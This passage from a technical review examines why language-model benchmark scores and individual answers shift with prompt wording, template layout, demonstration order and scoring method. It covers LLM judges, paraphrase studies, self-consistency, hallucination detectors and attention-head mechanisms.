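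Most of the early results depend on one of two automatic scoring methods. Log-likelihood scoring, which Sclar and colleagues call probability ranking, is the approach that Hendrycks and colleagues used for MMLU, where the model never writes an answer. For a prompt x and options a₁ to aₘ, the program records

chosen option = the aᵢ with the highest log P(aᵢ | x)

This works well if the model would naturally continue with one of the options in exactly that form. Suppose instead that the right answer is B and the template calls for a reply such as "Option B". The model might give "Option" a probability of 97% as the next word, and then give nearly all of the probability to B, so it would answer correctly if allowed to write its reply. But a program that compares only the probabilities of the bare letters directly after the prompt might find 0.4% for A and 0.3% for B, and would record the wrong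 answer. A template that ends with "The answer is" could avoid this, so accuracy would seem to depend on the wording even if the model's written answer were the same with both templates.

Some versions of this method compare the full text of the options, so the benchmark's choice of words matters. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one 1B model on a set of English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back. With standard scoring, the model trained on the original text led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a passage. When they instead gave each option up to six phrasings and counted only the most probable, that model's lead shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and it trailed by 1.3 points on HellaSwag.

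Janeiro and colleagues also found that rephrasing only the correct option raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points on ARC questions. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because keeping the most probable of several phrasings can only help the correct option. When every option was treated this way, the English models' scores changed by about three points at most, and sometimes fell.

In the second method, rigid answer matching, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the part where the answer should be. The program then tidies this text, for example by lowercasing it and removing punctuation, and compares it with a stored reference answer. Either the extraction or the comparison can fail. Under a common word-overlap measure, "Fifty years" gets only half credit against the reference "50 years" because only one of the two words matches.

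*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports a large drop in measured accuracy that came entirely from how a program matched answers. In a trial of whether a wrong hint lowers accuracy, the program counted 154 of 400 replies as correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. Every reply it marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had requested. Once the researchers deleted the markers, the program counted all 800 replies as correct. The hint had made the model add the marker more often, and the program scored this as a 38.5-point drop in accuracy.

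Sclar and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem. When they switched from log-likelihood scoring to matching the start of the written reply, the median gap between layouts rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model. Accuracy was lowest where models often wrote something other than a valid option. On the stereotype task, the better layout depended on the scoring method. Under log-likelihood scoring, the layout with colons scored 4.3% and the other scored 82.6%, but under matching they scored 61.2% and 33.2%. A claim that one of these layouts improves accuracy therefore needs to specify the scoring method.

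Having the model write its answer can raise or lower its score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% under log-likelihood scoring but 45.7% on written answers, while Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% under log-likelihood scoring to 85.9% on written answers.

### The same prompts with an LLM judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from these scoring methods. They tested four open models of 7B to 9B parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with twelve templates each. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, in whether letters or numbers label the options, and in the reply format they request. They scored the results both with the usual automatic methods and with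 an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The largest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 2.5 points.) For the other models on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation with the judge was between 0.5 and 2 points.

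The models' rankings also became more stable across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this by averaging the rank correlation between the models' scores over every pair of templates. A correlation of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The last column of the table comes from a separate check in which people marked the answers of one model per benchmark.

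| Benchmark | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations for the first three benchmarks cover only the four open models, because log-likelihood scoring needs probabilities that were not available for the commercial models. With all seven models, the judged correlation on GPQA rises from 0.50 to 0.90. A wide gap in ability between the commercial and open models could explain the rise, since it would keep the two groups in order under almost any template. The 0.50 figure is more relevant for choosing between models of similar strength, and at that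 level the choice of template could easily change which model ranks higher.

The automatic scorer for MATH simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equal, and its rankings were as stable as the LLM judge's. So an LLM judge isn't essential if the scoring program recognises different forms of the same answer.

The new stability could also have come from better models, so Hua and colleagues tested two older ones. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using the judge to score answers raised average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Scoring therefore probably inflated some of the swings reported in 2023 as well. But it may not explain all of them, because Sclar and colleagues mostly tested base models, which have had no training in following instructions and may fail to answer at all under an unfamiliar layout.

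The evidence on factual recall is weaker than the SimpleQA row suggests. Hua and colleagues had no automatic scorer for SimpleQA, so they could not check whether the judge reduced the effect of wording there. Their twelve templates also left the questions unchanged. Eleven added an opening line, such as a request to "Channel your inner detective", which comes close to giving the model a role, and the twelfth added nothing. The stable scores show that such openings make little difference to average accuracy on SimpleQA, but the experiment did not test paraphrases of the questions.

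### Could a judge hide real differences?

An LLM judge might make scores look stable by accepting wrong answers. Let a be the true accuracy under a template, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and g the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − f − g)a

If f and g are the same for every template, the judge's errors multiply any difference between templates by 1 − f − g. With both at 5%, a ten-point difference would be measured as nine points. To reduce Gemma-2's standard deviation from 28 points to 0.5, f and g would have to add up to about 98%, which would make the verdicts almost unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

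The human check rules that out. Three students marked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under twelve templates each. Agreement between the judge and the students' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, GPQA and SimpleQA. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed less with each other, so small differences between templates are harder to trust there.

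A judge can also add variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own ARC-Challenge answers, the standard deviation of their accuracy across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. For the other six models, the two judges' figures differed by at most 0.2 points. The wording of the judge's prompt may also matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions. One judge model chose the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and another did on seven. That test was tiny, and choosing the better of two responses is less clear-cut than checking a reply against a reference answer.

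A judge that accepts right answers in any form is appropriate for measuring what a model can answer, but software that reads only a bare letter still loses the answer when the model writes a sentence. For a developer of such software, the swings in measured accuracy under rigid matching are real failures, although a better parser or a stricter output format may fix them without making the model more accurate.

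The last column of the table shows that average accuracy can stay stable while marks on individual questions change. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini's answers got the same mark under all twelve templates for 44 of the 50 questions, though this includes any question where the model gave a different wrong answer each time. On GPQA, Gemma-2's answers got the same mark under every template for only 26 of the 50. For the other 24, the people marking the answers judged the model right under some templates and wrong under others.

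## How often individual answers change when the average does not

Rewording a question can change many of a model's answers while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. GPT-4.1 answered 1,040 SimpleQA questions as originally worded and in several paraphrases. When each question was scored by the most common result across its paraphrases, the model lost about 45 right answers and gained about 46, so its accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points. These counts are calculated from rates that Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Question, Different Answers* for 13 models on four benchmarks. The same pattern appeared in other experiments with shuffled demonstrations, shuffled answer options, and polite or commanding requests. The measured frequency of these flips depends a good deal on how the experimenters count them.

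### Paraphrases of factual questions

Faghih and colleagues took questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased them, using hints such as reordering the clauses or adopting a casual tone. Two automatic checks then removed any paraphrases that seemed to ask for something else. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Every model used greedy decoding.

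On the two factual benchmarks, LLM judges labelled each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the original wording and the majority of the paraphrases lead to different labels. The conflict rate is the share of questions whose paraphrases lead to at least two different labels. For accuracy, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers paraphrase j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, with N questions in total. Then

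right at least once = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

average accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ meanⱼ cᵢⱼ

always right = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

The table gives results for SimpleQA, in per cent.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Right at least once | Always right | Mismatch rate | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
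| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 18.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 21.8 | 47.2 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy was only 0.9 points below its accuracy under the original wording, yet 29.7% of its paraphrase sets had conflicting labels. Other rates in the paper imply about 39%, probably because they count the original wording as part of the set. GPT-4.1 answered nearly half of the questions correctly at least once, but only a quarter correctly every time.

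Some of these conflicts have little to do with facts, because "not attempted" also counts as a label. Qwen3 1.7B had the highest conflict rate on SimpleQA, but it answered at least one paraphrase correctly for only 2.4% of the questions. Nearly all its conflicts were therefore between a wrong answer and no answer, so the wording affected whether it guessed. For GPT-4.1, at most 24.2 of the 29.7 points can involve a right answer, because that is the difference between the share of questions it got right at least once and the share it always got right. A low rate can also be misleading. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch rate on SimpleQA, 1.8%, because it left 97% of the questions unanswered.

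Correctness labels also miss some flips, because two different wrong names both count as incorrect. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues found that two randomly chosen paraphrases of a problem led GPT-3.5 to answers that differed in correctness 16% of the time and in the number itself 24% of the time.

Faghih and colleagues treat "right at least once" as an estimate of what a model knows but cannot always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to write its own answer, because it could name thousands of cities as the capital of France, for example. But if a model has placed an event within a particular decade and guesses the year afresh for each paraphrase, it has a 10% chance each time and a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. More paraphrases would raise the "right at least once" figure and lower the "always right" figure, so neither means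 much unless the number of paraphrases is known. Even so, luck probably plays a limited part on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1-mini attempted almost every question, yet its whole set of paraphrases added only about seven points to its accuracy under the original wording.

Faulty paraphrases are a more serious concern for the conflict rate than for the mismatch rate, because one bad paraphrase can rarely change the majority. On SimpleQA, people agreed with the automatic checks on 96.9% of the pairs. If the other 3% or so really do ask something different, about a fifth of all sets of eight paraphrases contain at least one faulty question. On GSM8K, agreement was only 92.4%, so Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as an additional check. GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%. Imperfect paraphrases may therefore explain much of the remaining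 instability of strong models in arithmetic, but not that of weaker ones.

### Rewording compared with asking again

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, because the software and hardware that run it can produce slightly different probabilities each time. In a follow-up study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

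They then gave four models seven wordings of each question from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and sampled five answers per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which answers only about 1% of the questions correctly, so very few of its answers could change from right to wrong. Rewording therefore adds to the disagreement, although a noticeable part of it would occur without any rewording.

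The follow-up also gives a way to compare models that have the same average. Let A be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. If a user tries k randomly chosen wordings, then, averaged over questions,

chance of at least one right answer = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

chance that all k are right = average of Aᵏ

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly each time the wording changes, while another is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both average 50%. If a question is asked in five wordings, the first model has a 97% chance of being right at least once and a 3% chance of being right all five times. For the second model, both chances are 50% on a randomly chosen question. The first model would suit someone who can recognise a right answer, but the second would be better for someone who can't.

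Real models differ less than this. In 53% of 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other, one model was more likely to be right five times out of five and the other was more likely to be right at least once. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to be right all five times and 9.3 points less likely to be right at least once.

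In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how a change in tone affects answers to individual questions. They put each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times per prompt, at a temperature of zero. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Switching between the two changed GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the most extreme of the 198 differences, but they are too large to be chance. With 100 independent runs per prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most seven points, so even the largest of 198 chance differences would rarely reach 30 points.

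The differences nearly disappeared when averaged across the whole test. Meincke and colleagues used three thresholds for passing a question, which required the model to be right in all 100 runs, at least 90, or at least 51. GPT-4o's pass rate did not differ significantly between "Please" and "I order" at any threshold. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please" at the 51-run threshold, the only significant difference in six comparisons.

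The threshold had a much larger effect. With a standard prompt that specified the answer format, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions at the strictest threshold, 36% at the middle one and 47% at the loosest. Meincke and colleagues note that 30% is not significantly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. That baseline assumes a single guess per question, repeated 100 times. Someone who made a new guess each time would almost never be right all 100 times, so the comparison understates GPT-4o's performance.

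### Why gains and losses cancel

Gains and losses cancel here as they do between orderings of the same demonstrations, where the spread in accuracy was about √(d/2N) if a share d of N answers changed at random between right and wrong. With many prompts, it is easier to count the share f of the n questions in a test that are unstable. If the model has an even chance of getting each of these right under any given prompt, independently of the others, two prompts disagree on half of them. Then d = f/2, and

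standard deviation of accuracy = √(f/4n)

With f = 0.2 and n = 500, the standard deviation of the average is one percentage point. With 5,000 questions, it is only 0.55 points even if f = 0.6. A larger benchmark therefore has a steadier average even when individual answers are no steadier.

The variance of a model's result on an unstable question is highest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of getting it right. If the model gets it right under 90% of prompts, the variance is 0.09. √(f/4n) is therefore an upper limit on the spread as long as flips are independent, and a larger spread means that some flips happen together. This happens when a layout makes a model favour one label, as in the large swings of 2021 and 2023. A whole group of questions then changes in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel out.

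Independent flips better describe many recent results. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a test of four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. Paraphrasing did not detectably change any system's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

### Shuffled demonstrations and shuffled options

Ganesh and colleagues call this pattern prompt multiplicity, after earlier research on machine-learning models that are equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. They tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks, all in multiple-choice form. Their main measure is ambiguity, the share of questions whose answer differs between at least two equivalent prompts. For questions x₁ to xₙ and a set of prompts, with G(pᵢ(xₖ)) standing for the option that the model chooses for question k in prompt i,

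ambiguity = (1/n) · Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ 1[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

The term in the sum is 1 if any two prompts lead to different options and 0 otherwise. Unlike the conflict rate, ambiguity includes a change from one wrong answer to another.

On TruthfulQA, Ganesh and colleagues changed only the order of the six standard demonstrations, using 50 orderings. On Med-HALT, they used 20 orderings of the answer options. The table shows accuracy with its standard deviation, and ambiguity, all in per cent.

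| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0 ± 1.0 | 21.8 | 34.8 ± 0.4 | 60.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3 ± 0.8 | 17.1 | 34.6 ± 0.2 | 31.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 20.3 ± 0.9 | 19.6 | 28.2 ± 0.4 | 50.1 |

Across all 16 models, reordering the demonstrations changed between 14% and 23% of the answers on TruthfulQA. The spread in accuracy is close to what would be expected if answers flipped independently. For Llama2-13B-Chat, the formula gives a spread of at most 0.8 points on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, compared with the measured 1.0, so a few answers probably flipped together.

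On Med-HALT, the accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat stayed near 35% in every order, while about 60% of its answers changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct was equally accurate, but half as many of its answers changed. Part of the 60% may be due to a preference for certain positions in the list of options. A model that always chose the first of the five options would be right about 20% of the time in every order, but nearly all its answers would change. It would be extremely unreliable, but those changes would not be evidence of how firmly it had learned any medical fact.

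Ambiguity also grows with the number of prompts, because a question counts in full even if only one of 50 orderings gives a different answer. The rates for 50 orderings of demonstrations and 20 orders of options are therefore not directly comparable. For individual questions, Ganesh and colleagues use self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. This measure does not tend to grow with the number of prompts. A question with one differing answer in 50 has a self-consistency of 0.96. They treat an answer as consistent if this value is at least 0.8, which for a question with two competing answers means that about nine in ten prompts agree.

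By that standard, models were consistently right on only about 15% to 20% of the questions in TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, although their accuracy was 25% to 30%. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while many more of the errors on Med-HALT changed with the prompt.

### Consistent errors and random errors

Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but the Parks story is far more common in web text. Asked how many lobes are needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model answered one, two, three or four depending on the order of the options. The Parks answer looks like something the model absorbed from its training text, while its answers about the tooth look like guesses.

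Some answers counted as consistent errors are not mistakes. When asked for American winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, the model consistently chose an option with Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi over one with Feynman and Albert Michelson. The benchmark marks this as wrong, although Fermi became a US citizen. Some Med-HALT questions also refer to an image that the model never receives. Ganesh and colleagues' categories therefore depend on the answer key as much as accuracy scores do.

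The distinction between consistent and correct answers matters for software that tries to detect false answers. Many detectors compute a score from the model's probabilities, on the assumption that a model is less certain when it is wrong. Ganesh and colleagues tested four such scores on three benchmarks. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. At the 5% significance level, the average scores of consistent and inconsistent answers differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, but those of right and wrong answers differed in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

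Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these methods detect consistency and not correctness. That is too strong given six successes out of 12, and a test on averages cannot show how well a score would sort individual answers. But a weaker version of the conclusion makes sense, because without outside information a detector can measure only how strongly the model favours an answer, and the model can favour a popular misconception as strongly as a fact.

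In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 16 times, once with greedy decoding and 15 times with random sampling. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. One detector they tested, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are. Its score was the probability that a random wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. For four models on two sets of general-knowledge and science questions, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The wording of the questions never changed, so some of the self-consistent errors might still disappear under a paraphrase.

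That failure follows almost directly from the definition, because a measure of variation cannot pick out errors that do not vary. The results for a detector based on the probability of the model's answer are more informative: its scores fell from between 0.65 and 0.86 to between 0.46 and 0.63. Tan and colleagues also found that inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that continues, checking whether a model repeats itself will catch a shrinking share of its mistakes. A second model may help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

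### Retrieval can add instability

A common remedy for false answers is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds a relevant passage to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tested retrieval on two benchmarks built from Wikipedia, with ten paraphrases of each question. It increased the share of consistently right answers, but it also turned many consistent errors into inconsistent ones, because different paraphrases led the search program to different documents.

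One question was about a bar owner named Tarracino. Without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct nearly always chose the option that he retired in 1992, but the correct year was 1989. With retrieval, only some paraphrases of the question retrieved the document with the right year. The model chose the right year for those paraphrases and kept its old answer for the others, so its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. This drop was an improvement, because a user was more likely to get the right year than before.

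On the Wiki-FACTOR benchmark, the retrieved document changed with the wording for 73% of the questions that this model answered inconsistently and 27% of those it consistently got right. On the FEVER benchmark, the figures were 93% and 88%, so changes in the document explain much less of the inconsistency. Ganesh and colleagues used a search method that matches exact words, which paraphrasing is especially likely to disrupt. A search based on meaning might return the same document more consistently.

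The models in these experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and have at most 30 billion parameters. The tests were multiple choice and used the probabilities of the options to determine the answer, so they share the weaknesses of log-likelihood scoring. The effects may differ in size in current models, but the free-text results for GPT-4.1 make it unlikely that flips occur only in old models or multiple-choice tests.

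### Why some agreement rates look high

Hua and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini kept the same mark under every template on 88% of SimpleQA questions, and they take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the 12% that changed is close to the result for paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues found that the same model was right at least once on 22.5% of SimpleQA questions and always right on 8.4%, so its correctness changed on 14.1%. The match is partly luck, because Hua and colleagues' figure comes from six questions out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 24%. They also changed only an opening instruction, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself.

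Gemma-2 got the same mark on all twelve templates for 52% of GPQA Diamond questions, compared with about 3% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The mark changed at least once for the other 48%, which is within the range of ambiguity that Ganesh and colleagues found for medical examination questions. Accuracy could still look stable, because with f = 0.48 and 198 questions, independent flips give it a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points.

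The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the same kind of result. An agreement rate of 88% on SimpleQA is high partly because it includes every question that the model gets wrong each time. In Faghih and colleagues' data, GPT-4.1-mini did not answer any paraphrase correctly for 77.5% of the questions. It answered every paraphrase correctly for only 37% of the rest.

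## Why order and wording affect the model's output

Researchers have traced the effect of example order to biases towards certain answers and to specific parts of the network. Their explanations of wording effects are weaker because more of the evidence is correlational, showing only that two measurements vary together. Causal evidence requires changing the prompt, the training data or the network and observing the effect on the output.

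### Biases towards certain answers

Zhao and colleagues attributed GPT-3's large swings in accuracy to three biases. One is majority-label bias, the model's tendency to give answers that appear often in the demonstrations. When one label was more common in the SST-2 demonstrations, the 2.7B model usually gave that label too often. On LAMA, the fact-completion test, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

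Recency bias makes a model more likely to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model was strongly biased toward "negative". This bias could outweigh the effect of the more common label. After three positive reviews followed by a single negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour words that were frequent in its training text. On LAMA, GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was rare. On DBPedia, where all 14 categories are equally common, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

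Zhao and colleagues changed the balance and order of the labels, and the predictions changed, which is causal evidence for majority-label and recency bias. Their experiments do not show which part of the network is responsible. The evidence for common-token bias is a correlation of 0.67 between how often a DBPedia category name appears in ordinary text and how often GPT-3 chose it. With only 14 categories, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

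Each of the three biases tends to shift probability towards the same answer on every question. Under one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. Zhao and colleagues found that counting a review as positive only above 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model's probabilities therefore still largely separated positive reviews from negative ones, but the prompt had shifted the threshold between them. This shift is why whole groups of answers flipped together in the 2021 experiments, and why calibration, which corrects for it, can help.

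The biases probably matter less for open factual questions, where the demonstrations seldom contain an answer that the model could plausibly repeat.

### How a demonstration's place changes its representation

Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The network updates these states layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens. Most current language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. ("Causal" here describes the one-way flow of information and has nothing to do with the type of evidence.) Leaving out some details, the information that token i receives is

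Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i, where wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ), summed over k ≤ i

Here vⱼ is the information that token j offers, and sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant it is to token i.

Suppose a prompt contains demonstrations A and B, followed by the question. If A comes first, the tokens of B can attend to A, but the tokens of A cannot attend to B. Swapping the demonstrations reverses this. After one layer, the hidden states of both demonstrations therefore differ between the two prompts. The question's tokens can attend to both demonstrations in either order, but from the second layer on, the information they receive depends on that order.

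In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes models sensitive to order by comparing causal models with prefix models, in which each prompt token can use information from all the others. For each question, they used ten demonstrations in 20 random orderings. Among the questions that a model got right by majority vote over the orderings, they measured the share it got wrong under at least one ordering. SST-5 is a version of SST-2 with five grades of sentiment.

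| Model | Attention | SST-5 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | prefix | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | prefix | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | prefix | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 7B | causal | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 13B | causal | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | causal | 44.9% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | causal | 54.1% | 18.3% |

On MMLU, the causal models were about twice as sensitive as the prefix models, although both groups had similar accuracy. But this evidence is correlational, because the three prefix models all come from Google's Flan family and differ from the causal models in their training as well as their attention. Xiang and colleagues could not isolate the effect of attention by switching its type in a trained model, because doing so without retraining severely damages the model's performance.

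They also moved one demonstration to different positions in the prompt and compared the hidden states of one of its tokens across those positions. The similarity typically stayed above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as 0.55 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. As the explanation predicts, the state differed most when the demonstration came first and could not use information from the others.

Models also receive information about the position of each token, which gives order a second way to affect the output. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Qwen2.5-7B a simple prediction task with 16 examples and restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each example. The variance of the model's predictions across orderings fell about 21-fold, while its average error rose only slightly. Causal attention was still in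 place, so it can account for only a small part of the order effect on that task. The same change made performance much worse on a task where the first example had a special role, so models sometimes need position information.

Chlon and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on sequences like coin flips. Order had no effect when the networks received no position information, and a small effect when they received it in any of four standard ways. They conclude that position information, not the architecture, causes the order effect. However, they had designed these networks to ignore order without position information, so the first result was guaranteed. A network of several layers with causal attention would generally be sensitive to order even without position numbers. The experiment shows that position information can cause an order effect, but it does not rule out causal attention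 as another cause.

### Attention heads that favour late demonstrations

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, looked for the individual components that cause the order effect. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights wᵢⱼ. Gao and Gao studied three models with three to four billion parameters on a task where sentences of two classes, such as praise and complaints, have invented labels like "foo" and "bar". Because the labels are invented, a model can learn which class each one stands for only from the demonstrations.

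In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence to the hidden state of the label that follows it. About ninety heads in later layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching labels. The readers give more weight to later demonstrations, with the last weighted roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the first. About two dozen other heads, the "brakes", lower the probability of the most recent label.

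Gao and Gao measured how these heads affect the margin, ln P(right label) − ln P(other label). A rise of one nat in the margin multiplies the odds of the right label by e, about 2.7. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. Disabling 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads barely changed it. Disabling 24 brakes raised it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but the model then favoured whichever label came last.

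These interventions provide causal evidence that the brakes counteract a bias towards recent labels. The evidence that the readers create this bias is less direct because it comes from measuring their attention weights.

With twelve demonstrations, reordering had no effect on the average margin but moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. The average margin in this setting was 0.68 nats, or odds of about two to one for the right label, so a fall of one nat from that average would make the wrong label more likely than the right one. Again, answers change while the average stays stable, and part of the reason seems to be that the brakes cancel the pull of a typical prompt without matching the pull of each particular one.

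It is unclear what determines the strength of the brakes. Gao and Gao predicted that fine-tuning a model on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen them, but it did not. Their task involves copying labels from the prompt, so the results may not apply to questions that require the model to recall a fact.

### A mathematical account of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function of a hidden state h. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point, gives the change in the log-probability of an answer y:

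Δ log P(y) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h₀) · Δh

The gradient ∇ log P(y | h₀) describes how steeply the log-probability changes as each number in h changes. A product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths, so

|Δ log P(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the two hidden states are 5 apart, the log-probability can change by at most 0.5 nats. A small bound would guarantee that rewording has little effect.

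Liu and Chu computed this limit for eleven models with up to four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, images of the same class mostly moved closer together through the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they disperse prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them.

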